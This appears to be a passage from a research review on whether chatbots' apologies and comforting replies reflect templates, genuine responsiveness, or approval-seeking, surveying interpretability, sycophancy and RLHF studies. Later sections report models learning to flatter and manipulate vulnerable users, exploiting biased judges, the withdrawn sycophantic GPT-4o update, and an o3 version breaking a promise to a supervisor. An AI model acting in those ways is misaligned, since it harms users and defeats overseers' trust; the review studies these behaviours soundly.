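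This suggests that post-training mostly changed the assistant's general mood rather than teaching it a new emotional reaction for each situation. That would fit the responsive explanation, in which the reactions come from human writing, but it would also fit a template that gives every reply a similar tone. It fits less well with a version of the strategic explanation in which post-training builds a separate emotional response for each type of user. However, the analysis averaged over conversations and did not measure whether Claude adapts to what individual users reward.

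In one prompt, a user who has stopped talking to most people asks Claude not to tell them to spend less time with it. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both the pretrained and final versions of the model. The pretrained version expressed concern, but also said it was honoured by the user's trust and offered to maintain their "special connection". The final version said it was worried and described the isolation as a warning sign. Post-training moved the reply away from what the user clearly wanted to hear.

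A single example cannot rule out approval-seeking in other conversations, and raters other than the user may have preferred the franker answer. But it shows that a strong "loving" representation can precede either a flattering reply or a frank one. The pretrained version is also an imperfect example of a network without an assistant's habits. It described itself as an AI assistant created by Anthropic in answer to another prompt, so its training text probably included material about such assistants.

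### From the user's emotion to the reply

Bollepally and colleagues traced emotions from the user's message to the reply in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model. They used people's descriptions of situations in which they had felt one of ten emotions, including fear, loneliness and gratitude. A linear probe on the model's activations identified the emotion in 63.6 per cent of 800 test descriptions, compared with 54.6 per cent for a classifier using only the wording and 10 per cent expected from guessing.

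Unlike most of the studies of demographic traits, this study reports a wording floor, which the probe beat by 9 percentage points. On Garg's scale, with the ceiling set to 1, the normalised score is (0.636 − 0.546) / (1 − 0.546), or about 0.20. The probe's share of the achievable improvement is probably larger, because no reader could always tell which of ten overlapping labels someone had chosen. The probe was no better than the wording classifier at telling "afraid" from "terrified" (60.3 per cent against 61.4), but it was better at telling "devastated" from "sad" (75.5 per cent against 66.7).

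To study replies, the researchers gave the model 200 opening messages, 20 for each emotion. The direction for each emotion was the average activation for that emotion minus the average over all the descriptions. The researchers measured how closely each message and reply aligned with the direction for the user's emotion. The average cosine similarity was 0.239 for messages and 0.125 for replies, and the reply had a lower similarity than the message in 77 per cent of cases.

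The drop was largest for "furious", at 0.269. It was 0.229 for "angry", 0.140 for "afraid" and 0.086 for "anxious". Replies to grateful users were slightly more aligned with gratitude than the users' own messages were. Bollepally and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The model may be calming angry and frightened people appropriately, or training may have biased it toward positive and neutral language whoever it is talking to.

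The responsive explanation predicts the first and the template explanation predicts the second, but the average drop fits both. The study did not include replies from human listeners, which would be a useful comparison. If people's replies showed the same drop for anger and fear, the model's positive tone would look less like a product of its training. Researchers could also give the model pairs of messages about the same event, one from an angry user and one from an anxious user, and check whether its replies differ in ways that suit each.

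The replies kept some information about the user's emotion. Of the ten directions, the one for the user's emotion was the closest match for 36.5 per cent of replies, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. For devastated users, it was never the closest. The matches may come partly from the topic, since a reply that mentions a dented car will resemble other texts about damaged property, many of which are about anger.

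The study also found that, while the model wrote, words in the user's message related to the emotion received 1.89 times as much attention per token as other words. But the researchers chose these words by how closely their activations matched the emotion's direction, and more attention does not show that the words influenced the reply. The instructions may have contributed too, since they cast the model as a medical assistant and asked it to rate how emotional each situation was. Some opening messages barely expressed the emotion they were labeled with, such as one in which a "furious" user said only that they had spent five hours baking a cake.

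The probe results suggest that even a small model represents something about the user's emotional situation, not just word counts. Bollepally and colleagues did not edit any activations, so it remains open whether that representation shapes the reply.

### A common form for empathic replies

Gueorguieva and colleagues studied the replies themselves and divided empathic writing into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing what the person said, giving advice and sharing a similar experience. In their first study, three models and 27 people with a background in psychology responded to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Human coders marked each tactic in the 593 replies, turning each reply into a sequence of letters that stand for tactics.

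The researchers looked for a common pattern by examining these sequences by eye and using a search program to suggest extensions. They wanted the pattern to match as many replies, and cover as much of each one, as possible. The resulting pattern begins with an optional expression of emotion, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that", followed by any mixture of paraphrasing and validation. Then comes optional encouragement, followed by advice, information and more paraphrasing. Later parts offer validation, encouragement or a more hopeful view of the situation, and then more advice.

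A second study tested for the same pattern in newer models' replies to 1,000 other posts, using a language model to label the tactics. The human replies this time were highly rated Reddit comments.

| Writers | Study | Replies that match | Share of each matching reply covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
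| People with a psychology background | 1 | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 59.9% | 81.1% |
| Reddit commenters | 2 | 6.4% | 90.3% |

The pattern was therefore rare among Reddit commenters but fairly common among people with psychological training, though the researchers could not rule out that some of the trained people had used AI. Part of the difference in the second study arises because about 68 per cent of the commenters talked about their own experiences, which the pattern does not include. None of the models in the first study did this. There is good reason for a chatbot not to invent a similar experience, so this difference is weak evidence of whether it takes the user's feelings into account.

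The comparison is also between a single model and many people. Even if each counsellor followed much the same form with every client, responses from a group of counsellors would still vary. But six models from three families shared the pattern, which suggests that it comes from practices that chatbot developers share.

In the first study, 500 participants rated the models' replies as more empathetic than those of human writers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, and the human writers 3.71. The participants didn't know who had written the replies, and they were reading replies to someone else's post rather than their own. In *What Users Cannot See*, untrained evaluators also had trouble noticing when a reply endorsed the user's view of a situation. A high empathy rating may therefore not reveal the difference between the two answers about the prophetic paintings.

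### How a fixed form can depend on the user

A user model could determine whether the chatbot uses this form at all, how much of each tactic goes into a reply, or what the paraphrases and comforting sentences say. The pattern Gueorguieva and colleagues found allows for all three. A reply can match it by validating the user once before giving advice or by alternating between paraphrasing and validation six times. Replies to a nervous flyer and a bereaved dog owner can both match it without having a sentence in common. So even if every reply matched the pattern, the network might still be using a detailed representation of each user.

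Their study cannot show what makes a chatbot adopt the form in ordinary use. All the posts came from people seeking support, and the instructions told the models to write an empathic response, so a model could offer comfort without representing the user's distress. A better test would leave out the instruction and mix distressed messages with neutral ones that use similar vocabulary. The experiment with "Hi, Claude." suggests that a representation of the other speaker's emotion might be enough to start a comforting reply, though it is unclear whether its vectors represent the user's fear or the reassurance itself.

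The proportions of the tactics could vary even if the form is always the same. *What Users Cannot See* found that the mix of soothing, reframing and endorsing changed with the model's persona and with cues in the user's message. A frightened user might get three sentences of validation and one of advice, while a curious user might get the reverse. Such differences would count against the template explanation only if they appeared when a researcher changed the model's representation of the user's fear and kept the message the same.

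The content of the reply is the weakest evidence of the three, because much of it can be copied from the user's message. Paraphrasing appeared in at least 95 per cent of each model's replies, but a network can turn "I'm overwhelmed" into "it sounds like you're overwhelmed" without inferring anything about the person. A paraphrase would be more informative if it named a feeling the user had only implied, such as a fear of dying when someone mentions having written letters to their children. Even then, the network might just associate such letters with that fear, whoever wrote them.

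Researchers could test which parts of a reply depend on the user by strengthening and weakening the model's representation of the user's fear and counting how often each reassurance tactic appears. If "I'm so sorry to hear that" appeared equally often in every condition while the amount of validation rose and fell, the apology-like opening would be a stock phrase and the validation would be a response to the user.

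## Apology when a user objects

Alnasser and colleagues published an exchange in which a user asked when the Berlin Wall fell and the chatbot correctly answered 1989. When the user objected that the claim didn't seem correct, the chatbot replied, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." It apologized for a correct answer while repeating it. The study offers the most direct evidence on what prompts such apologies because it kept the chatbot's first answer fixed and varied only the objection.

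### Scripted objections to fixed answers

The researchers used 210 questions from seven fields, including health, law and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. Each of 14 models answered every question, and the researchers then objected to each answer in several ways.

The scenarios used six kinds of scripted objection. A user could dispute the truth of a claim, its evidence, its agreement with established knowledge, the model's competence, the model's right to give advice, or the harm its advice might do. Three of these kinds applied to facts, three to explanations and five to advice. With 70 questions of each type and three strengths of objection, this gave 70 × (3 + 3 + 5) × 3 = 2,310 scenarios. A mild objection to a fact was "I don't think that's quite right", and a strong one was "That's completely false". None of the objections insulted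 the model.

Llama 3.3 70B, also one of the 14 models, labelled all 32,340 replies. On a sample of 320, it agreed with a human expert 97 per cent of the time about whether the reply contained an apology. The kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.94. The labels for what happened to the original claim are less reliable. Kappa was 0.52 when the labeller had to choose between kept, softened, dropped and replaced, and two human experts agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.54. It rose to 0.67 when the labeller only had to decide whether the model had broadly kept its claim or given it up.

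### Apologising without giving way

The models apologised in a third of replies. They kept their original claim in 59 per cent of replies with an apology and 68 per cent of those without, so replies with an apology were only slightly more likely to change the claim. About one reply in five combined an apology with an unchanged claim.

Keeping the claim was often the right choice, since two other language models judged about 96 per cent of the first answers to factual questions correct. When the first answer was correct, the apology needs explaining, at least if it admits a mistake. Some apologies only expressed regret for a possible misunderstanding.

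The models differed widely. Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 kept their claim in more than 85 per cent of the replies in which they apologised, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B backed down more often than they kept theirs. Size and capability do not explain the difference, since the researchers classed both Grok 4.1 and Haiku 4.5 as frontier models. The same kind of objection could also have opposite effects on two models. When users disputed a fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 22.8 percentage points more often than usual, and a small DeepSeek model kept its claim 25 points less often. A mechanism that produces apologies in one chatbot may therefore work differently in another.

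The mechanism that leads a model to agree with a user's stated opinion probably doesn't explain its apologies when a user objects, because an objection like "That's completely false" contains no alternative answer for the model to adopt.

### Stronger objections bring more apologies

The models apologised in response to 22.5 per cent of mild objections, 33.1 per cent of medium ones and 42.4 per cent of strong ones. Alnasser and colleagues report that revisions did not increase correspondingly, but they don't give revision rates for each strength of objection.

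All three explanations predict the rise in apologies. "Completely false" might trigger a template more readily than "not quite right". A responsive network would represent a more annoyed user and react as people do to annoyance. A strategic network would estimate that it had more approval to win back.

The lack of a matching rise in revisions is a little more informative. A chatbot that sought approval by any available means should also revise its answers more often as users pushed harder. But a strategic chatbot might only apologise, since an apology does it no harm and a false answer may later lose the user's trust. The result is therefore evidence only against the crude version of the strategic explanation, in which the chatbot seeks approval by any means. It easily fits the template explanation, because an objection could trigger the apology while a separate process determines how the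 chatbot handles the claim. It also fits the responsive explanation, since a shop assistant may apologise to an angry customer without agreeing that the shop was wrong.

The strength of an objection is also hard to separate from its content. A user who writes "completely false" is alleging a bigger mistake than one who writes "not quite right", and a bigger mistake calls for an apology whatever the user's mood. The researchers chose the wordings themselves and did not independently check how forceful people found them. They also did not report how well a classifier could predict the apologies from the objection's wording alone. Such a classifier might do very well, because the objections came from a limited set of scripts.

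The study can't show whether a chatbot's model of the user affects its apologies, because the users were given no traits. The chatbot had only a question and a scripted objection from each user to go on.

Training on suitable replies can teach a model to apologise with little regard for the person or the occasion. *SaFeRDialogues* (2021) trained dialogue models to respond gracefully when someone criticised them for saying something unsafe, and the models apologised about 90 per cent of the time. In one model with 2.7 billion parameters, five replies made up 85 per cent of the output. All five contained "I'm sorry, I", a phrase found in 2 per cent of the human replies. Under one training set-up, a quarter of the replies in ordinary chat also contained "sorry", and only 40 per cent of those suited the context. Current chatbots have had much broader training, and their apologies in the Alnasser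 study were far less automatic.

### Whether an apology wins approval

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 participants judged rote, empathic and explanatory apologies for a chatbot's mistakes. They generally preferred explanatory apologies, but their preferences varied with the mistake and the person. A chatbot that apologised to win approval would therefore have a reason to explain its mistakes, and some reason to adapt its apologies to the user.

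*Chatbot apologies* (2025), a philosophical paper, compares output such as "My apologies for the error", which explains nothing, to a bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold. A simple count of apologies treats this formula the same as a detailed account of what went wrong. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve components that a study could count separately, including the word "sorry", acceptance of responsibility, an explanation, an offer of repair and a promise to do better. A network could produce the word "sorry" without any model of the user, but such a model would be more useful for acknowledging how the mistake affected this particular person.

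There is little evidence from real conversations that apologies placate people. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) analysed 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of which came from people testing and comparing chatbots. Software flagged hostile language in 3.16 per cent of the messages that followed an apology and 1.66 per cent of those that followed other replies. After adjustment for features such as refusals and the length of the conversation, the odds of hostility were 1.56 times as high after an apology. They were 1.25 times as high after further adjustment for hostility in the user's previous message.

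These are only associations, since a conversation that is going badly can produce both apologies and insults. The pattern also reverses between models, as those that apologised more received less hostility overall. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in the models' users and training. They also had a language model audit 60 replies that their software had marked as apologies. It judged 53 to be genuine apologies, but 30 of those deflected the complaint without fixing the problem.

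An earlier study of students found that stock apologies predicted continued engagement, which seems to suggest the opposite. However, a user can stay engaged while being hostile. Even an apology that reliably annoyed users could be strategic in origin, if the network had learned what pleased raters during training and wrongly predicted what would please later users.

### Steering a negotiator towards apology

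Researchers can make a model apologise more by editing its activations. Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) did this in *From Passive to Persuasive*, using simulated sales of second-hand goods with Llama 3.1 8B as the buyer and a Mistral model as the seller. They averaged the buyer model's activations over cooperative bargaining lines, subtracted the average for uncooperative ones, and added the difference at an early layer that a patching method had identified as influential.

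They compared this with no steering, with written instructions to bargain politely and skilfully, and with adding the same direction at every layer and token. Standard politeness software counted the replies that contained an apology.

| Buyer | Apologies in a single reply | Apologies in a longer exchange |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 8% | 10% |
| Written instructions | 18% | 20% |
| Steering at every layer and token | 20% | Not tested |
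| Steering at the selected layer | 31% | 36% |

Apologies rose along with other signs of courtesy. In the single-reply test, steering at the selected layer also raised expressions of gratitude from 15 to 44 per cent and indirect requests from 11 to 37 per cent, while directness fell from 48 to 19 per cent. The researchers started from a pair of example lines that contrast a willingness to compromise with a flat refusal, and neither contains an apology. GPT-4 wrote the additional examples, which may have included some apologies. The researchers did not compare steering with random directions of the same size.

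The extra politeness had little clear effect on the bargaining. Agreement rates and prices did not differ significantly between steering and written instructions. A buyer steered at the selected layer got a significantly better price than an unsteered buyer in the single-reply test, but not in the longer exchanges.

Like steering Claude with the "loving" vector, the edit changed the model's own manner rather than what it represented about the user. The experiment therefore shows that apology is easy to adjust by changing a network's internals, but it doesn't show what adjusts apology in ordinary use.

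### Apologies between AI agents

Researchers usually can't check whether a chatbot behaves differently after apologising to a user, but in a game they can look at its next move. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told two copies of the same model how a round had ended and let each decide whether to apologise. Each copy then saw the other's message and chose its next move. The study covers four models and 8,640 games.

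For two of the models, apologies depended on who was at fault. In games where the players also had information about an earlier round, GPT-5.5 apologised 95 percentage points more often when it had exploited a cooperative partner than when the partner had exploited it. The gap was 97 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14 for Claude Opus 4.8. Mistral Large 3 apologised 11 points *less* often when it was at fault. The two situations differ mainly in who did what, so a template that responded only to individual words would have trouble distinguishing them. GPT-5.5 and Gemini must have represented who exploited whom, but this doesn't require representing the partner's character or feelings.

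Claude's apologies also depended on what its partner had done before. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both players had apologised in the earlier round, and 23 per cent of the time if only Claude had. This is closer to adapting to a particular partner, although the prompt stated the history, so Claude did not have to infer it.

Mistral's apologies looked more formulaic. In two of the published examples, it wrote "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation", once after exploiting its partner and once after being exploited.

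Apologies did not reliably predict what the models did next. After exploiting its partner, Claude cooperated in 73 per cent of games when it apologised and 41 per cent when it did not. After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated in 49 per cent of games when it apologised and 94 per cent when it did not. The experiment did not control whether the models apologised, so these differences do not show that apologising changed their behaviour.

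In a second experiment, an apologising player could also take on some of its partner's penalty points, which might make the apology seem more trustworthy. The table covers the 30 games per model in which the player had just exploited its partner.

| Model | Apologised and paid | Payer then cooperated | Both then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
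| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Claude's paid apologies were followed by cooperation less often than its unpaid ones. Both players cooperated after 9 of its 16 unpaid apologies, but in only 3 of the 14 games where it paid to apologize.

In the 30 games of this second experiment where Mistral's partner had exploited it, Mistral apologised every time, spoke of rebuilding trust, and then defected every time. Its partner cooperated in 21 of those games, so the apology could have been a strategy to encourage cooperation. But Mistral may simply have confused the two options, since its messages also urged both players to choose the one that meant defection, as if it were the cooperative choice. Ufeoshi and colleagues do not treat the mismatch between Mistral's messages and its choices as evidence of deception, and an error can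 easily look like a strategy when researchers see only the output.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether a chatbot apologises more or less often when the user's age, gender, status or expertise varies, or when researchers edit the chatbot's representation of the user. Whether that representation affects how often the chatbot apologises is therefore untested.

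In the closest editing experiment, researchers strengthened Claude's vector for an angry human, and Claude apologised in reply to a greeting. This result comes from a single published sample.

The closest studies that vary information about the user measure agreement rather than apologies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages that called for correction or caution, with and without information about the user. Placing a user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when it came from a different person, while a long stretch of unrelated analytical text lowered it slightly. Part of the effect may therefore come from personal context in general rather than from what the model represents about this user. *Interaction Context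 Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) accounts for users' gender and political views when analysing how closely a model's political explanations match their opinions, but it does not count apologies either.

A direct test could use the existing 2,310 scripted scenarios and add one sentence about the user to each, such as "I'm a retired judge" or "I'm a student". Automatic labels for apology are reliable, and chance has little influence on whether a model apologises. When Alnasser and colleagues ran 18 scenarios five times each on three small models, the apology label stayed the same 96 to 99 per cent of the time.

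If 32.7 per cent of replies contain an apology, as in the study, and each reply counts as independent, running every scenario once per user on one model gives a difference between the two users with a standard error of:

√(2 × 0.327 × 0.673 / 2,310) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

A gap of 4 points between the judge and the student would then be nearly three standard errors from zero. This calculation is rough because many scenarios share a question, but comparing the two users' replies within each scenario would be more precise. Measuring how much of the gap is due to the user model would take more replies, as in the worked example with the same two users.

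The researcher would also have to patch the representation of status between the two conversations, since the word "judge" alone might trigger formality. For annoyance, a useful control would be a user who repeats someone else's objection: "My brother says that's completely false, but I think you're right." A template triggered by the wording would still produce an apology, while a network that tracks the user's displeasure probably would not.

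The researcher could separate the strategic explanation from the responsive one by adapting the test in which a frightened user rewards alarming answers. In the new version, the user is angry and has responded coldly to every earlier apology, so a network whose apologies depend on expected approval should not apologize again.

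## What training on human approval teaches a model about its users

A chatbot that keeps apologising to someone who dislikes apologies may have learned the habit from other people's ratings. Training on ratings favours the same style of response for everyone unless the raters' tastes differ and the conversation gives good evidence of those tastes.

### A worked example with two raters

RLHF makes a chat model more likely to give replies that raters, or a reward model that predicts their ratings, score highly. Suppose two raters, Anna and Ben, each send half of the messages and rate the replies to their own messages out of 10. The chat model can either open with comfort or go straight to the facts. The numbers in this example are invented.

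| | Anna: comfort | Anna: facts | Ben: comfort | Ben: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar tastes | 9 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Opposite tastes | 9 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

If the raters have similar tastes, comforting everyone earns an average of 8.5, and adapting to each rater can't improve on that. If their tastes are opposite, comforting everyone earns 7, giving everyone the facts earns 6, and adapting to each rater earns 8.5.

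A very simple network shows how training finds these solutions. It has two adjustable numbers: *b*, a general leaning towards comfort, and *w*, an extra leaning that counts in favour of comfort for Anna and against it for Ben. The total leaning is *b* + *w* for Anna and *b* − *w* for Ben. Let *A* be the number of extra points that Anna gives comfort over facts, and *B* the same for Ben. If the network starts out equally likely to give either reply, the first adjustments are proportional to:

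change in *b* = (*A* + *B*) / 2

change in *w* = (*A* − *B*) / 2

With similar tastes, *A* is 5 and *B* is 2, so *b* changes by 3.5 units and *w* by 1.5. The network mostly learns to comfort people in general, and *w* stops mattering once the network comforts both raters nearly every time. With opposite tastes, *A* is still 5 but *B* is −3, so *b* changes by 1 unit and *w* by 4. The network then mostly learns to tell Anna from Ben.

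In practice, the model has to infer who is writing. If it does so correctly with probability *q*, adapting gives an average rating of 8.5*q* + 4.5(1 − *q*), because replies based on a wrong inference average 4.5. This beats comforting everyone only if *q* is above 0.625. Using a clue that is right 80 per cent of the time would raise the average rating from 7 to 7.7, but using one that is right 60 per cent of the time would lower it to 6.9.

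Now suppose Anna and Ben rate randomly chosen messages, regardless of who wrote them. The text no longer indicates who the rater will be, so *q* is 0.5 and adapting earns only 6.5. Comforting everyone is the better policy, even though the raters disagree.

Raters other than the user can still reward a model for paying attention to the user. Suppose the raters think frightened people should get comfort and curious people should get facts. They give 9 to a reply that follows this rule and 5 to one that breaks it. If half of the users are frightened and half are curious, comforting everyone averages 7 and adapting to each user averages 9. The model benefits from representing the user's fear, but it doesn't need to predict whether the user will approve of the reply. Ratings can therefore strengthen a habit of responding to the user's state as well as a strategy of seeking approval.

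### What strangers' ratings reward

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general, not how to exploit one person's quirks. The main exception is when annotators hold the conversations themselves, because their messages then reveal something about them.

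Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and others as evidence that people may rate a reply more highly when it supports their own biases, and that RLHF may contribute to sycophancy. They add that it was still unclear how much sycophancy came from this training and how much from the pretraining text. A network could satisfy raters who favor agreement by inserting whatever opinion a message contains into a template that endorses it, without any model of the person.

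Later work shows more directly how models learn to exploit a rater's weaknesses during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in an AI judge so that it favoured certain words, formats, tones or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bias. Its scores from the biased judge kept rising, while its scores without the bias levelled off or fell. The paper suggests that this didn't happen in the other two settings because the favoured behaviour was too rare for the model to come across it. Comforting and apologetic phrases are already common in chatbots' replies, so a model would easily discover a bias towards them.

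The habits a chat model learns in training may depend on which reward model is used. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a small comparison of two. One rewarded confident wording and heavier formatting, while the other penalised them. Both reward models strongly penalised sycophancy, which counts against the idea that reward models always favour flattery. However, each result rests on only two pairs of replies.

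If annotators generally like a certain form of comfort, training on their ratings should make it common in many models. Gueorguieva and colleagues found a shared pattern in empathic replies, which fits this prediction. Sofroniew and colleagues found that post-training shifted Claude's emotion vectors in much the same way for neutral and emotional questions, which also fits. Neither study traced its result to particular ratings.

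### Learning to single out a few users

When users rate replies to their own messages, a model can get higher ratings by adapting to each user. Williams and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote thousands of messages from imaginary users who were tempted to gamble, smoke, steal or do something else harmful. Each message came with notes on the user's background and character, like those a chatbot's memory feature might keep.

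A second copy of Llama then played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with new conversations. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage harmful behaviour. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medication from work to sell, and the model called the plan clever.

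The researchers then changed most of the users so that they did not reward harmful encouragement, and the notes described these users as independent. The remaining users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they did reward it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible or dependent, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while still giving the rest appropriate advice. This model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered its harmful replies.

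The notes made the vulnerable users easy to spot, so the researchers tried other cues, making half of the users vulnerable. In one version, the only cue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to encourage the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart by what they said next. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of the rest.

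These experiments provide strong evidence that training on users' own feedback can produce a policy that depends on the user. The result for favourite colours also shows that the network may need to represent very little. A rule such as "encourage people who like red" would earn high ratings without the model estimating approval when it replies. A strategic reply, as defined earlier, also has to change when a different one would win approval. A researcher could test this with a user who likes red but has objected to every encouraging answer so far. A model that only follows the rule would keep encouraging this user.

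The model comes closer to estimating approval in the version with identical openings, because it had to distinguish users by their responses. But particular responses could also have triggered encouragement directly, and the researchers did not look inside the network to check.

Williams and colleagues let one model write down its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to manipulate people for their supposed benefit. They suggest that training had taught the model to rationalise the behaviour being rewarded. They also warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply, so it is weak evidence for any of the three explanations.

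### How simulated users differ from ordinary raters

The simulated users differ from ordinary raters in ways that probably made targeting easier. They rated replies to their own messages, which many paid annotators don't do. Every conversation received a score, whereas real users often don't rate a reply at all. Vulnerable simulated users also consistently rewarded the same kind of reply, but two equally gullible real people may want different things.

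The researchers admit that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, but argue that it is enough for a small minority of real users to give feedback like this. That argument is persuasive about the incentive, but the experiment can't show whether a network would learn to identify that minority from the noisy feedback of millions of people. Harmful behaviour also increased when they repeated the training with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not peculiar to Llama.

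They did not test real users, which they say would be costly and might raise ethical problems. They instead cite a study from the same year by Wen and others, in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual questions and code. That study supports the claim that real raters can unintentionally reward misleading answers, but it concerns tactics that work on annotators in general and does not show a model adapting to one person's weaknesses.

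### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It withdrew the update, starting on 28 April, after finding that the new version was too agreeable. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

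The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In a trial before the release, users seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

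The episode confirms that user feedback can push a widely used chatbot towards telling people what they want to hear, but it provides much less evidence about how the chatbot represents its users. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, treated it as a fault in ChatGPT's "default personality" and noted that no single default could suit everyone. That description fits a general form of sycophancy that pleased most raters. Neither of OpenAI's statements reported examining the network's activations or comparing how the model treated different kinds of user.

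Some of the behaviour did vary with the message, since a chatbot can only fuel anger that someone has expressed. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of dependence in its definition, under which a reply is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less truthful or less balanced. Warmth towards every user, whatever they write, would not qualify, but a template that affirms whatever feeling a message contains could meet all three conditions.

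OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. This suggests that information about the user mattered in those cases, but it doesn't show what the network did with it.

### Whether networks represent expected approval

The strategic explanation requires the network to represent, as it writes, something like how well a reply will be received. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found what may be part of such a representation in Qwen3-8B. They used 300 scripted conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user answers only "+1" or "−1". For each paragraph written after the player had worked out the rule, they took the average activation after the point where the paragraph satisfied the rule and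 subtracted the average before it.

The resulting direction tracked the model's apparent expectation of success, even in unrelated tasks. On maths problems, activations lay further along it when the model was confident in its answer. Steering towards low value made the model go back and correct itself, and steering towards high value made it persist. A user's objection might also lower the value and so prompt an apology, but Jiang and colleagues did not test objections or apologies.

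They tested how preference training affects this direction by training 50 copies of the model to choose one particular word from a list, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred word had the highest value of the words offered in 21 per cent of trials before training and 36 per cent afterwards. The effect also appeared in ordinary sentences containing the word. When copies had to use their preferred word in naming parts of a computer program, they wrote fewer explanatory comments, as a model steered towards high value does.

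A stock phrase such as "I'm so sorry to hear that" could gain value in the same way. The network would then represent the phrase as a sign that the reply was going well, whoever the user was. A model could therefore use a template and still have an internal estimate of success. To support the strategic explanation, a researcher would need to show that a comforting phrase loses value when the user dislikes comfort, and that this loss causes the network to choose another reply.

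Other research concerns the grader, the person or program that scores replies during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper distinguishes this from merely behaving in ways that earned high scores in training, which a model can do without representing a grader.

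In their test, they train two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents describe graders as preferring one style of code and users as preferring another, and the second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy adopts the style its documents attribute to graders, the model is following graders' preferences. The preferences need to conflict because a model that learned only what graders like might assume that users like it too.

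The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership. In a related test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had read that graders reward finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had read that they reward honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

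Højmark and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Marks and others used similar documents to teach models what reward models prefer, and the models then acted on those preferences. A model trained this way might comfort everyone because it was taught that reward models prefer comforting replies. Its replies would be aimed at a reward model's approval rather than the user's, and need not depend on the user at all.

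Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking mainly in coding tasks, and found a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports. They did not test ordinary chat, but they suggest that the same model might reason about graders when it writes code and rely on rules of thumb for satisfying users when it chats. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly attributes misbehaviour in current models more to drives and heuristics than to active pursuit of a goal. Reassurance and apology could easily come from rules of thumb of this kind.

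### Looking for the grader inside the network

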